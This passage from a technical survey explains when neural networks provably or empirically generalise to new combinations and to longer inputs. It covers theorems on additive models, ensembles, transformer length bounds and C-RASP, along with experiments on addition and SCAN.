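| The same, but some positions never occur | Separate parts | 0.895 |
| The sprites are always nearly alike, so one hides much of the other | Separate parts | 0.589 |

The one network that scored −0.500 had reached 0.948 on combinations like those in training, so an ordinary test would not have revealed the failure. In the run with missing positions, the errors were concentrated at those positions.

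In another variant, the model also learned how transparent each pixel should be. No dataset can then meet the third condition, but the model still scored 0.979 over all combinations. The conditions are therefore sufficient but not necessary.

### Learning the final step as well

In the sprite experiments, the designer supplied the rule for combining the parts. Ahuja and Mansouri (2024), in *On Provable Length and Compositional Generalization*, let the model learn part of that rule too, but only within a narrow family. Their simplest architecture is a deep set, which processes every token in the same way and adds up the results:

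*h*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) = *σ*(*A*[*ψ*(*x*₁) + … + *ψ*(*x*ₜ)]).

Here *ψ* is a learned function, *A* is a table of learned weights, and *σ* is a fixed invertible function. The theorem assumes that the true function has the same form, with its own *φ* and *B* in place of *ψ* and *A*. Each token must take every value in its range during training, though the tokens need not occur in every combination. The training inputs must also form a solid region, without isolated points or infinitely thin slices, and the model must reach the lowest possible squared error on unlimited data. The model is then correct on every combination of tokens and on sequences of other lengths.

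The proof uses the same idea as the additive table. Because *σ* can be inverted, a perfect fit means that the sums inside it are equal:

*A*[*ψ*(*x*₁) + … + *ψ*(*x*ₜ)] = *B*[*φ*(*x*₁) + … + *φ*(*x*ₜ)].

If one token changes and the others do not, only that token's terms change, so *Aψ*(*x*) and *Bφ*(*x*) can differ only by a constant *c*. Summing over *t* tokens gives *t* · *c* = 0, so *c* is zero. The model therefore agrees with the true function on each token, and hence on any combination of tokens. Ahuja and Mansouri prove a similar result for a simplified transformer with one attention layer and no softmax, the step that turns attention scores into proportions in standard transformers. Their result requires every pair of tokens to vary freely.

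The restrictions on the family are essential. If *ψ* and the final step could be any functions, the family would include one that equals the true function on all training combinations and is wrong by a fixed amount on the others. Ahuja and Mansouri acknowledge that this shows only that such a solution exists, not that gradient descent can reach it. They leave the stronger argument to future work, but report experiments in which high-capacity models failed.

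### A condition on the hidden values

Li (2025), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Provable Compositional Generalization in Neural Networks*, aims for a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. The condition is that the network's steps follow the true steps of the task, its hidden values distinguish everything that matters, and they distinguish nothing else. Li's example has three inputs, each 0 or 1. The first step outputs 1 if *x*₁ and *x*₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and the second compares that result with *x*₃ in the same way. Training covers all eight input combinations except 100 and 110.

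Suppose a network also works in two steps and computes a hidden value *h* from *x*₁ and *x*₂. If *h* is 5 for the pair 01 and 7 for 10, the network can fit all the training data. But its second step never received a 7 together with *x*₃ = 0 in training, so its output for 100 could be anything. If *h* is the same for both pairs, the second step receives the same input for 100 as for 010. Training included 010, so a network that fits the training data must also give the correct output for 100, which is 1. Similarly, if *h* is the same for 11 and 00, the network gives 110 the same correct output as 000.

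The extra distinction in this example depends on the weights, so a two-step architecture alone does not guarantee success. A designer could rule out the extra distinction by allowing *h* only two values. To fit the six training inputs, *h* must then have the same value for 10 as for 01, and the same value for 11 as for 00. All weights that fit those six inputs therefore also get the other two right, which makes the generalisation architecturally required.

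Li checked the proofs with Lean 4, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. But the claim that the condition is necessary depends on the assumption that a model cannot provably generalise unless each of its steps has received in training every input it receives in testing, "or an equivalent condition holds". This assumption already contains much of the conclusion. In the additive model, the adding step never receives *g*(2) and *h*(2) together during training, but its answer is guaranteed because the designer fixed the step as addition. The assumption therefore holds only if "equivalent" includes fixed operations of this kind.

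### Which assumptions one can check

Some of these conditions are easy to check when the components of each example are labelled. One can then count which values occur in training and, if the combining rule is known, check whether every part is visible. Photographs and ordinary text do not come with such labels. The fit to the training data can be measured, but it is never perfect, and the theorem of Wiedemer and colleagues does not limit how much a small training error can grow on new combinations.

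The form of the true function is the hardest assumption to check. In the additive example, every value of the interaction *k* fits the three known cells equally well. Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) make the same point in *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* about predicting beyond a single range of training data. The choice of features, labels and model family determines what the network predicts outside the range but barely changes its performance inside it.

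*Concept Modulation Models* (2026) studies models of how data change with some attribute. It proves that two models that agree on the observed settings also agree on a new one exactly when certain identities relating the models also hold there. Data from the observed settings alone cannot confirm that the identities hold in the new setting, so the modeller needs another reason to believe they do. Testing a few new settings can support or refute an assumed form for the models, but conclusions about the untested settings still depend on that assumption.

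### Answers that training fixes

Training can also restrict the answers of a model whose architecture leaves them open. Suppose the additive model gets an extra weight *p* for each cell:

*f*(*a*, *b*) = *g*(*a*) + *h*(*b*) + *p*(*a*, *b*).

It can now fit any table, including one with an interaction, so the architecture permits any value for *f*(2, 2), whatever the three known cells contain. But if all the weights start at zero, gradient descent never changes *p*(2, 2), because no training example uses it. The trained model therefore outputs *g*(2) + *h*(2), as an additive model would.

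This sum is not 6, however. Minimising the squared error by gradient descent leads to these weights:

| | Value at 1 | Value at 2 |
|---|---|---|
| *g* | 5/3 | 4/3 |
| *h* | 4/3 | 5/3 |

The extra weights become *p*(1, 1) = 0, *p*(1, 2) = 5/3 and *p*(2, 1) = 4/3. The model fits all three known cells but outputs 4/3 + 5/3 = 3 for the fourth, because the weights for individual cells account for part of what *g* and *h* needed to learn. The procedure guarantees the form of the answer, but the answer is wrong even though the data came from an additive table.

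Lippl and Stachenfeld (2024), in *When does compositional structure yield compositional generalization?*, prove the general result for kernel models, which apply a fixed transformation to the input and train only a final linear layer. They assume that the similarity of two inputs depends only on how many components they share. For inputs with two components, such a model can learn any training data, but its output on an unseen pair must be a sum of one value per component. They call the part of the fit that goes to individual training pairs, rather than to components, a memorisation leak.

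The additive form rules out some tasks. Suppose A and B belong to one class, D and E to another, and the correct output is 1 for a pair from the same class and 0 otherwise. In an additive model, the outputs for (A, B) and (D, E) must have the same total as those for (A, E) and (D, B), but the correct totals are 2 and 0. A kernel model of this sort therefore cannot learn the relation from some pairs and extend it correctly to the rest, although its architecture permits weights that would do so. Very wide networks can behave almost like kernel models, and Lippl and Stachenfeld report that the theory also captured the behaviour of several deep image networks on similarly structured tasks.

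*Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models* (2026) reports when a layer trained on an image model's internal codes transfers reliably to new combinations of concepts. For yes-or-no labels and a standard classification loss, each concept must contribute its own vector to the code, and the vectors for different concepts must be at right angles. Changing an object's shape then moves the code in a direction that doesn't affect a detector for its colour. The paper also proves that this arrangement is sufficient. But the result assumes that the codes already exist, and a network trained from scratch may not produce such codes.

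### Modules and the features they receive

Designers often try to obtain systematic behaviour by dividing a network into modules, each meant to handle one part of the task. *On the Specialization of Neural Modules* (Jarvis, Klein and colleagues, 2024) examines whether training makes the modules specialise as intended. In its simplest example, eight objects differ in size, shape and colour, with two options for each. The network receives these features as inputs, along with a separate unit for each object that is active only for that object. Some of its outputs depend on the shared features, and others are unique to one object.

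A network can learn the shared outputs from the three features alone or partly from the identifying units, but only what it learns from the features alone would carry over to new objects. If it used only the features, there is a 57% chance that three randomly chosen objects would provide enough information to learn the rule, and a 91% chance that four would. The network needs to see all eight objects to learn what is unique to each.

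Jarvis and colleagues solved the equations for how linear networks with one hidden layer change during training from small random weights. They proved that a dense network, in which everything passes through the same hidden layer, never learns to rely on the shared features alone. This holds for every dataset in the family they studied, even though some setting of the network's weights would rely on those features alone.

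The reason is easier to see in a single layer that starts with all its weights at zero and learns to report an object's colour as +1 or −1. Its four training objects are chosen so that their features vary independently. Gradient descent gives the colour input a weight of 0.8, and each object's identifying unit contributes the remaining 0.2 of the output. A new object's identifying unit still has a weight of zero, so the output is 0.8 or −0.8. The sign is correct, which is enough for a classifier judged only by sign. But the network fails the stricter standard of Jarvis and colleagues, which requires the identifying units to have no influence.

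Separate hidden layers for the two kinds of output help only partly, because the identifying units can still influence the shared outputs. The network becomes fully systematic only when one module handles the shared features from input to output and receives nothing else. The designer must therefore know the correct division in advance. Jarvis and colleagues give the example of a module meant to recognise red, which may learn to recognise Ferraris instead if many of the red training images show a Ferrari logo. If every object's label in the data is arbitrary, no arrangement of modules will predict the label of a new object, because there is no shared rule to learn.

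They also tested nonlinear convolutional networks on images of three handwritten digits in a row. One set of outputs labelled each digit, and another labelled the whole number from 0 to 999. A network with shared layers learned the digit labels more slowly and predicted them less accurately on new images. Splitting the same number of filters between two separate paths reduced the error on the digit labels to near zero in both training and testing. This supports the prediction that the two sets of labels interfere with each other. But the experiment separates only the outputs, so it does not test the claim that the inputs must also be perfectly divided.

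### The average of an ensemble

The theorems about dense networks and kernel models guarantee a limitation, but Gerken and Kessel (2024) prove in *Emergent Equivariance in Deep Ensembles* that training can also guarantee a symmetry. An ensemble averages the predictions of networks that start from different random weights and train separately. If the training data include every transformed copy of every example, this average is equivariant for any input, even if the individual networks are not. This holds at every moment of training, including before the first step.

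A network with two weights illustrates the reason. Its input is two pixels, and the symmetry is a mirror reflection that swaps them. With weights 0.9 and 0.3, the network outputs 0.9 for the image (1, 0) and 0.3 for its reflection (0, 1). Its mirror twin, with weights 0.3 and 0.9, outputs 0.3 and 0.9. The average output of the two networks is 0.6 for both images. Random initialisation makes a network and its twin equally likely. Training on a dataset that contains every image and its reflection changes the twins in mirrored ways, so they remain twins. The average output over all possible starting weights therefore stays symmetric, even for images unlike any in training.

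Gerken and Kessel's proof assumes infinitely wide networks, a finite group of transformations, squared error and an average over infinitely many starting points. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* (2024) removes the assumption of infinite width and also covers continuous groups of rotations and training on small batches with random transformations. Its two main conditions are that the distribution of starting weights is symmetric and that transforming any permitted weights gives weights the architecture also permits. Ordinary square filters meet the second condition for quarter turns because they stay square when rotated, but filters with weights in only some corners do not meet it. A designer can check both conditions before training, unlike the assumption that the true function is additive.

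Real ensembles are finite, so their averages are only approximately symmetric. In one test, Gerken and Kessel trained networks to predict the energy of a small grid of magnets. Rotating the grid by 90 degrees does not change its energy. On random inputs far outside the training range, individual networks' predictions varied across the four orientations by 82% of a typical energy. For large ensembles of wide networks, the average prediction varied by about 0.8%.

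They also trained image classifiers on pictures of clothing and tested them on handwritten digits. They counted how many orientations of each digit received the same label as the original. The compared methods had roughly the same total number of weights:

| Method | Matching labels out of 4 | Matching labels out of 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Augmentation alone | 3.41 | 12.77 |
| Augmentation with an ensemble of 100 | 3.85 | 15.24 |
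| Rotational symmetry built in | 4.00 | 15.08 |

The built-in symmetry was exact for quarter turns. Smaller turns required estimating new pixel values, which slightly disturbed the symmetry. None of the labels could be correct, because a classifier for clothing has no label for a digit. The theorem guarantees only that the ensemble treats the orientations alike.

The finite-width study trained ensembles of 1,000 small networks on digits and tested them on photographs. With symmetric filters, the ensembles gave matching labels to an average of 3.89 of the four orientations. With asymmetric filters, the average was 3.66, or 3.82 when the starting weights were made symmetric. *Ensembles provably learn equivariance through data augmentation* notes that the theory does not fully explain why ensembles that violate its conditions come so close to equivariance. The guarantee concerns the ensemble's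 average, so someone who trains a hundred networks and deploys only one loses it.

### Proofs about one finished network

Once training is over, a proof can use the values of the weights directly. In the ring example, training with augmentation might leave each of the free linear map's sixteen weights within 0.01 of its correct value of 0 or 1. If the four input numbers all lie between −1 and 1, each contributes an error of at most 0.01 to any output, so no output can be wrong by more than 0.04. Checking sixteen weights proves this bound for infinitely many inputs, however training found the weights. Another seed would produce different weights, which would need a new check.

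Li's condition offers another way to construct such a proof. In the example with three inputs, one can record the trained network's value of *h* for each of the six training inputs. If *h* takes exactly two values and they match the two possible results of the true first step, the network must also be correct on 100 and 110. Testing all eight possible inputs would be just as easy here, but the method would save work on larger tasks, where a few steps recur in many combinations. Li also applies the condition to the "jump" task in SCAN, but in a mathematical argument that does not rely on experiments.

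Nonlinear steps make these proofs much harder. A common type of unit outputs zero when its input is negative and passes the input on unchanged when it is positive. The network is linear as long as each unit's input stays on one side of zero, but twenty units can have over a million combinations of sides. Calculating the range of possible values at each layer avoids checking every combination separately, but ignores how the values are related. If *x* lies between 0 and 1, then *x* − *x* is always zero, but using only the ranges gives anything from −1 to 1. These overestimates can build up over many layers until the bound is too loose to be useful.

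The proof also needs a precise statement of what counts as correct. The ring, SCAN and the three-input task each have one, but nobody has a formula that separates all photographs of hammers from all photographs of wrenches. For a photograph classifier, a more realistic goal is to prove a narrower property, such as that the label of one particular photograph stays the same as long as no pixel changes by more than a stated amount.

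## Length generalisation in transformers

Ahuja and Mansouri's guarantee of generalisation to longer sequences covers a transformer with one attention layer and no softmax. The transformers in general use have many layers and a softmax, and their architecture permits weights that produce correct outputs at every training length but fail on longer inputs. Any success they have on longer inputs is therefore incidental. Theorists have still tried to predict which tasks these transformers will generalise on, and experiments have now tested those predictions.

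### How a transformer keeps track of position

A transformer represents each token as a vector and updates the vectors layer by layer. Within a layer, an attention head at position *i* computes a score *a*ᵢⱼ for every position *j* up to and including *i*. The softmax turns these scores into weights that add up to 1:

*w*ᵢⱼ = exp(*a*ᵢⱼ) / [exp(*a*ᵢ₁) + … + exp(*a*ᵢᵢ)].

The head then returns the weighted average of the values at those positions. If all the scores are equal, this is a plain average. For example, if every "a" contributes 1 and every other token 0, a head at the end of "abaab" returns 3/5, the share of a's so far. A head can also put nearly all its weight on one position, which lets it look up a single token.

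Scores that depend only on the tokens ignore their order, so most designs add a positional encoding:

| Encoding | How position enters | Past the training length |
|---|---|---|
| Learned absolute | Adds a trained vector for each position to the token's vector | The vector is missing or untrained |
| ALiBi | Subtracts a penalty proportional to the distance *i* − *j* from the score | The formula still works, with larger penalties than in training |
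| RoPE | Rotates the vectors so that position affects the score only through *i* − *j* | The formula still works, at unfamiliar distances |
| FIRE | Adds a learned function of the distance, scaled by the current position | The scaled distance stays between 0 and 1 |
| None (NoPE) | Only through the rule that a head cannot look ahead | There is nothing to extend, but averages cover more tokens |

Learned absolute position vectors have the same weakness as the free linear map in the ring example. If no training sequence has more than 50 tokens, the network either has no vector for position 51 or has one that still holds its random starting values. Engineers can train all the vectors by starting each short sequence at a random point in a longer window, but the network still never sees two distant positions in the same sequence.

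A positional encoding whose formula works at any length may still fail to generalise to longer sequences. Han, Chai and Wang (2026), in *A Positional Realizability Theory of Length Generalization in Single-Head Attention*, fitted a single head that uses position alone to a task at one length, applied it unchanged to longer sequences, and counted the new positions where it still picked the right token. With RoPE, a head that attends to the previous token scores 100%, because the distance is always 1. A head that copies the first half of a sequence into the second half scores zero, because it must look back 5 positions in a sequence of 10 but 20 in a sequence of 40. ALiBi fails even on the previous token, because its penalty always gives the current token more weight. In this restricted setting, the score perfectly separated the combinations of encoding and task that generalised from those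 that did not. A head that also uses the content of the tokens can avoid these limits.

Longer inputs usually contain both positions and distances between tokens that were absent from training. *Distance generalization in transformers* (Nevermann and Gros, 2026) separates the two by keeping the context at 256 tokens and varying only the delay before the network has to repeat a ten-token passage. After training on delays of 15 to 25, networks without positional encoding generalised best to other delays, and networks with RoPE generalised worst. Transformers can therefore fail at unfamiliar distances even when every position is familiar.

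### A learner that prefers simple transformers

Huang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, proved conditions under which an idealised learner must generalise to longer inputs. For each length *n*, the learner receives the correct output for every input of up to *n*/2 tokens. It then picks a transformer with a window of *n* tokens that reproduces all these outputs exactly and whose complexity score is within 1/*n* of the lowest among such transformers. The score rises with the number of layers and heads, the numerical precision and the size of the weights, and includes a penalty that discourages attention based on position alone between distant tokens.

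The theorem concerns tasks that a single algorithm can perform at every length. The algorithm must be one that a transformer could carry out, and it may use position only through repeating patterns, such as odd and even positions, and references to nearby positions, such as the previous token. For any such task there is a length *N*₀ such that, for every *n* above *N*₀, the transformer the learner chooses is correct on all inputs of up to *n* tokens.

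The proof works by elimination. For such a task the complexity score stays below a fixed limit, so the learner chooses among finitely many algorithms. Each wrong algorithm makes its first error at some length, and the training inputs eventually reach that length. For example, an algorithm that follows the correct rule up to 60 tokens and then always answers "yes" can fit the training data while inputs have at most 60 tokens, but not once they get much longer. After every wrong algorithm has been ruled out, those that remain are correct at all lengths. The guarantee therefore applies to the outcomes of a training procedure, since the architecture still permits the wrong algorithms.

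For tasks outside this class, the learner cannot keep generalising while its complexity score stays bounded. The theorem does not rule out generalisation from *n*/2 to *n* tokens on these tasks.

### Counting brackets and checking parity

Huang and colleagues identify tasks in the class using C-RASP, a small programming language that Yang and Chiang introduced in 2024. A C-RASP program is a fixed list of lines, each computing a number or a true-or-false value at every position. A line can count the earlier positions where something is true, add or compare counts, or combine true-or-false values. Counting corresponds to an attention head that gives every position equal weight. Huang and colleagues extended the language with the two permitted uses of position and proved that their theorem covers every task with a C-RASP program.

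Checking whether brackets balance is such a task. One program has five lines:

1. *open* is the number of "(" so far.
2. *close* is the number of ")" so far.
3. *bad* is true if *close* is greater than *open*.
4. *errors* is the number of positions so far where *bad* is true.
5. Accept the string if, at its last position, *errors* is 0 and *open* equals *close*.

On the string "())(" it computes these values:

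| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | ( | ) | ) | ( |
| *open* | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| *close* | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| *bad* | No | No | Yes | No |
| *errors* | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The totals match at the end, but the program rejects the string because a closing bracket came before its opening bracket. The same five lines work for a string of any length, so the theorem predicts that length generalisation will succeed.

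Parity is the task of deciding whether a string of a's and b's contains an even number of a's. C-RASP can count the a's, but it has no operation for the remainder after dividing by 2. A program could instead check whether the count is on a list of the even numbers from 0 to 50. This is correct for every string of up to 51 tokens, but it rejects a string of 52 a's. Longer strings need a longer list, and Huang and colleagues prove that no single C-RASP program works for every length, even with the added information about position. Periodic positions do help if the string contains only a's, because the number of a's then equals the length.

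They exclude other tasks by measuring how much information must pass from the first half of an input to the second. If each half has *N* tokens, a task in the class needs at most a constant times log *N* bits. That is enough for counts, since ten bits can store any number up to 1,023. But repeating an arbitrary string of 1,000 binary symbols takes 1,000 bits, so copying arbitrary strings is outside the class. Adding long numbers is also outside it.

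Copying becomes possible when no token in the original repeats. The network can look in the original for the token it has just written, then write the token that follows it there. This mechanism is called an induction head. In "cat", only "t" follows "a", but in "banana", an "a" may be followed by "n" or by the end of the word.

Huang and colleagues trained transformers on lengths up to 50 and tested them on lengths up to 150. They used eight algorithmic tasks and 17 regular languages, which are sets of strings that a machine with a fixed amount of memory can recognise. They had found C-RASP programs for 13 of the languages and proved that the other four have none. The networks generalised on the tasks with programs and failed on the rest. However, the researchers had searched for network settings that did well on lengths up to 100, so the results show that a suitable setting exists, not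 that any reasonable setting would work.

### How long the training sequences must be

The theorem guarantees that *N*₀ exists but gives no way to calculate it. Later work asks how long the training inputs must be, under different assumptions:

| Source | Networks | Training length that suffices |
|---|---|---|
| Huang and colleagues | Any depth; learned absolute positions or none | Finite but unknown |
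| Izzo and colleagues | One layer, limited precision | An explicit formula |
| Izzo and colleagues | Two layers, unlimited precision | Grows with the size of the weights |
| Yang and colleagues | Two or more layers, no rounding inside attention | No computable limit |
| Yang and colleagues | Any depth, rounding everywhere | Exponential in the size of the network |
| Henry and colleagues | Any depth, rounding everywhere, no positional encoding | A formula that also covers the number of examples |

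Izzo, Nichani and Lee (2025), in *Quantitative Bounds for Length Generalization in Transformers*, use the idea that a short input can stand in for a long one. If a one-layer network only averages over tokens, a string with 600 a's and 300 b's has the same effect as one with two a's and one b. Two networks that agree on all short strings must then nearly agree on long ones. Their bound for one layer is proportional to the larger of

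2^(*p*/*γ*) and *L*²Δ⁷*s*⁶*τ*²/*ε*².

Here *p* is the number of bits of precision, *γ* the smallest gap between different attention scores, *L* a measure of the size of the weights, and *s* the number of different tokens. The repeating position pattern has period Δ, nearby positions are those within *τ* tokens, and *ε* is the permitted error. With 16 bits of precision, the first term is 65,536 for a gap of 1 and over four billion for a gap of 0.5. For a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, *s*⁶ alone is 10³⁰. These lengths are sufficient but may be far longer than necessary, so the formula is more useful for showing what makes a task harder than for planning a training run.

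For deeper networks, there may be no formula for a sufficient training length. Yang, Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), in *Length Generalization Bounds for Transformers*, prove that no algorithm can compute such a length from the maximum size of a C-RASP program, even for programs with only two levels of counting. They show how to turn any equation in whole numbers into a program that accepts a string only if the string encodes a solution. An algorithm that gave a sufficient length would therefore make it possible to determine whether each such equation has a solution, by trying every string up to that length. Yuri Matiyasevich's work showed that no algorithm can do this.

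The same result holds for transformers that do not round numbers inside attention. Real hardware rounds them, and with rounding Yang and colleagues obtain a bound that grows exponentially with the size of the network. They also show that some tasks need lengths that grow this fast. For example, a program that accepts only a string of exactly *n* a's can store *n* in binary, which takes only twenty digits when *n* is a million. Strings shorter than *n* cannot distinguish that program from one that accepts nothing.

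These are worst cases. Yang and colleagues report that Chen, Ma and Li had already shown in 2025 that a task with one level of counting, such as deciding whether a string has more a's than b's, needs lengths that grow only with the square of the largest constant in the program.

Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, also consider how many training strings are needed. With rounding everywhere, a network can be described as a finite-state machine that never returns to a state it has left. Let *C* be an upper limit on the number of changes of state in a machine that tracks both the learned network and the correct one. If the two networks agree on all strings of up to *C* tokens, they agree on all strings. For *N* random training strings of up to *K* tokens, the error on longer random strings is at most a constant divided by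 *N* · *a*(*K*), where *a*(*K*) is the probability of at least *C* successes in *K* trials that each succeed with probability 1/*s*.

With two tokens and *C* = 15, *a*(*K*) is 1/32,768 at *K* = 15 and about 0.57 at *K* = 30, so doubling the length cuts the number of strings needed for the same bound by a factor of about 19,000. Fewer, longer strings also worked better in Henry and colleagues' experiments. But their guarantee of a small error on longer strings requires training lengths of at least *s* times *C*, which is more than 100,000 × *C* tokens for a vocabulary of 100,000. It also assumes random strings, and real text is not random. Their learners are idealised too. One draws weights at random until they fit all the training data.

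### Seven theories against trained networks

Altabaa, Schnabel and Tomlinson (2026), in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test*, compared C-RASP with six other theories of what transformers can do. They trained networks of three sizes with nine positional encodings and five seeds, for a total of 135 runs per task. Training inputs ranged in size from 8 to 32, and test inputs went up to 256. A task counted as solved if at least one run scored above 90% at every test size, on a scale where guessing scores zero.

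| Theory | What it assumes about transformers | Correct predictions of length generalisation |
|---|---|---|
| C-RASP | Attention averages equally over earlier tokens | 13 of 16 |
| Star-free | Each head selects one earlier token | 10 of 16 |
| AC⁰ | Each head selects one token, earlier or later | 8 of 16 |
| TC⁰ | A shallow circuit that can count sets the upper limit | 8 of 16 |
| MPC | Positions exchange messages in a few rounds | 8 of 16 |
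| BAPO | Little information passes from earlier to later tokens | 8 of 16 |
| Sensitivity | Tasks are hard to learn if changing one input bit often changes the answer | 5 of 6 |

The networks failed on 10 of the 16 tasks, so predicting failure every time would have been right 10 times. Of the theories that made predictions for all 16 tasks, only C-RASP did better. This fits the view in *Length Generalization for Transformers via Compression* (2026) that C-RASP is the most predictive framework its authors know of.

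Two of C-RASP's three errors concern brackets with limited nesting depth. It predicted success with one kind of bracket and with two, but no run succeeded on either task, although the networks could learn both when the training and test lengths were the same. The task worked through above has one kind of bracket and unlimited nesting. C-RASP's prediction of success there counts as correct because one of the 135 runs succeeded, but a typical run failed.

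The third error concerns a task that an induction head can solve. C-RASP predicted failure, but networks with 5 of the 27 combinations of size and encoding generalised. Altabaa and colleagues used a version of C-RASP in which counting is the only way to move information between positions. Huang and colleagues' extended version can refer to the previous token and covers some forms of this task, so the error may not count against their framework.

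A prediction can also be correct for the wrong reason. The networks failed on parity, as C-RASP predicted, but they never learned it at any length. Even with 65,536 training examples of size 8, their accuracy on the training data was only 50% to 59%. Altabaa and colleagues think the sensitivity theory is closest to the real cause. Changing any one symbol changes the parity, and a network that computes such a function stops working if its weights shift slightly, so it is hard to find by training.

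They also tested five pretrained language models on sizes up to 128, without letting them write out their reasoning. C-RASP's predictions were right on 12 of 17 tasks, whereas always predicting failure would have been right on 15. The models could not reliably tell which of two symbols was more common in long inputs, although small networks trained for that task could. GPT-5, a 2025 model, solved most of the tasks when it could reason in writing. The theories describe a single pass through the network, so they do not apply to answers produced this way.

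### Adding long numbers

Addition was a common test of length generalisation before any of these theorems. *Universal Length Generalization with Turing Programs* (2024) lists early results in which networks generalised only from 8 digits to 9, or from 10 to 11. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly*, Zhou, Alon and colleagues (2024) trained transformers on numbers of up to 40 digits, and the best of ten runs reached over 98% accuracy at 100 digits.

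They combined FIRE with randomised position numbers and changed the format of the sums. They wrote the digits in reverse, so that each step needs only two digits and the previous carry, and put a letter before each digit, using the same letter for digits in the same place. The sum 576 + 361 = 937 becomes a6b7c5+a1b6c3=a7b3c9. The letters let the network find the right digits by content, as in copying without repeats. None of the encodings generalised without the letters.

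All ten runs used the same design and the same data in the same order, and differed only in their starting weights. All were perfect on the lengths they had trained on, but their accuracy on longer numbers varied widely. It also varied between runs that had the same starting weights but saw the examples in a different order. This is direct evidence that the design permits both success and failure on longer numbers. Zhou and colleagues concluded that nothing inherent in transformers prevents length generalisation. The design does permit it, but most of their runs fell short of the best one.

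Longer training inputs helped more than larger networks did. Networks trained on up to 10 digits did not extrapolate, while those trained on up to 20, 30 and 40 digits extrapolated to 25, 45 and 100 digits respectively. A network with 5 million weights reached 80% accuracy at 100 digits and outperformed one with 268 million. Stronger regularisation reduced the variation between runs only slightly.

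Huang and colleagues later proved that ordinary addition lies outside their class, which fits the failures without special formatting. Altabaa and colleagues cite studies from 2024 and 2025 that succeeded with improved methods, which gave the network extra information about digit positions. In their own runs without such help, addition did not generalise to longer inputs. Even when training and test lengths were the same, accuracy on larger sums varied widely between seeds, so the sensitivity that Zhou and colleagues found remains.

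### What the theorems imply for a training run

An actual training run does not meet the proof's assumptions about training. It uses only a sample of the short inputs, and gradient descent does not search for the transformer with the lowest complexity score. Huang and colleagues argue that ordinary starting weights keep the penalty on positional attention small in wide networks, which would give real training a similar preference for low complexity, but they do not prove that training ends at a simple solution. Nobody knows whether a given run has passed *N*₀. As *Barriers to Universal Reasoning With Transformers (And How to Overcome Them)* (2026) notes, the guarantee is for networks with absolute positional encodings or none, whereas Nevermann and Gros describe RoPE as the industry standard for large language models.

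For a task in the class, the theorem shows that a solution for all lengths exists and that a learner with a strong enough preference for simplicity would find it. This is a reason to expect success more often on such tasks, and the experiments with small networks mostly support this. However, the theorem does not give the probability of success, which can be very low, as in the brackets task.

Yang and colleagues argue that if learning is hard with perfect data and perfect optimisation, it must be harder for gradient descent. This is true of guaranteed success on every task of a given size. A particular run may still succeed, because training may favour the correct algorithm long before the data have ruled out every alternative, but there is no general way to certify that the run has seen enough data.

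A theory that considers only the task and the encoding also makes the same prediction for every seed. At best, it could have predicted that some of Zhou and colleagues' ten runs would succeed, but not which ones. Identifying those required testing the networks on 100-digit sums, and these tests don't show how the same networks would perform on 200-digit sums.

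## Systematic generalisation that emerges through training

Ordinary networks have often failed on new combinations of familiar words, even when these are no longer than the training sentences. Their architecture permits weights that fit every training sentence but give wrong outputs for new combinations, so any success is incidental. Experiments since 2017 have shown that changing the training data can take networks from failing on almost all new combinations to succeeding on almost all of them.

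### Ordinary networks on SCAN

Lake and Baroni first tested SCAN on recurrent networks, which process a command one word at a time and then produce the actions one at a time. They tried 180 designs on each split and trained each design from five sets of starting weights. The best design for each split reached these average scores:

| Split | Accuracy on test commands |
|---|---|
| Random | 99.8% |
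| Longer outputs | 20.8% |
| "Turn left" seen only in isolation | 90.3% |
| "Jump" seen only in isolation | 1.2% |

On the random split, a network trained on only 4% of the commands translated about 93% of the others correctly, and one trained on 2% managed about 54%. However, even the 2% sample contained every shorter command that the test commands joined with "and" or "after", so the networks mostly had to join commands they had already seen.

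The networks did poorly on the longer outputs partly because they stopped too early. When Lake and Baroni forced the best design to produce the right number of actions, its accuracy rose from 20.8% to 60.2%.

The 90% accuracy for "turn left" is not good evidence that the network had learned the rule. A typical run made 45 mistakes, all on commands in which one half was "turn left" or "turn left thrice". The network could translate "jump right and turn left twice" but not "jump right and turn left", although a person who understood the first command would be very unlikely to fail on the second.

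A small translation experiment gave a similar result outside SCAN. Lake and Baroni added 1,000 copies of "I am daxy" and its French translation to the training data of an English-to-French network. The network then correctly translated only one of eight new sentences containing "daxy", such as "he is daxy". It got all eight right with "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions.

### Explanations of the failure on "jump"

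*Compositional generalization in a deep seq2seq model by separating syntax and semantics* (2019) attributes the failure on "jump" to biases that really exist in the training set. In SCAN's new-verb split, "jump" appears only on its own in training, and nothing in the data shows that this is accidental, so a network that fails may have learned a real pattern. *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argues that SCAN does not necessarily test for strong generalisation.

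In *Rearranging the Familiar*, Loula, Baroni and Lake (2018) tested networks on new combinations of familiar words, rather than on an unfamiliar word. The networks had seen "jump", "around" and "right" in many commands and had to translate the new combination "jump around right". According to Hupkes and colleagues, this produced considerably more evidence of generalisation, but Loula and colleagues still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally. Hupkes and colleagues also report that convolutional networks did better on SCAN than recurrent ones, though the convolutional networks' errors followed no rule.

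Lake and Baroni had already tried giving the network more evidence about "jump". They added some composed commands, such as "jump twice", to the training data and tested the rest:

| Different composed "jump" commands in training | Accuracy on the others |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% |
| 8 | 38.3% |
| 16 | 77.8% |
| 32 | 88.4% |

They took the gradual rise as a sign that the network was not using rules, because a learner that had the rule for "twice" should need only the meaning of "jump" to carry out "jump twice". That seems right, but the table also shows how much a few dozen examples among thousands can change the outcome without a change to the network's design.

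### Variety in the training data

The extra commands added both examples and variety. Wold, Charpentier and Simon (2025) separated the two in *Systematic Generalization in Language Models Scales with Information Entropy*. They used a version of SCAN with eight verbs, in which every command has two halves joined by "and" or "after". When the joining word is "and", one verb never occurs in the first half of a training command but always occurs in the first half of a test command. If the verb is "jump", a training command might be "squat twice and jump left", and a test command "jump left and squat twice". For "after", the same rule applies to the second half.

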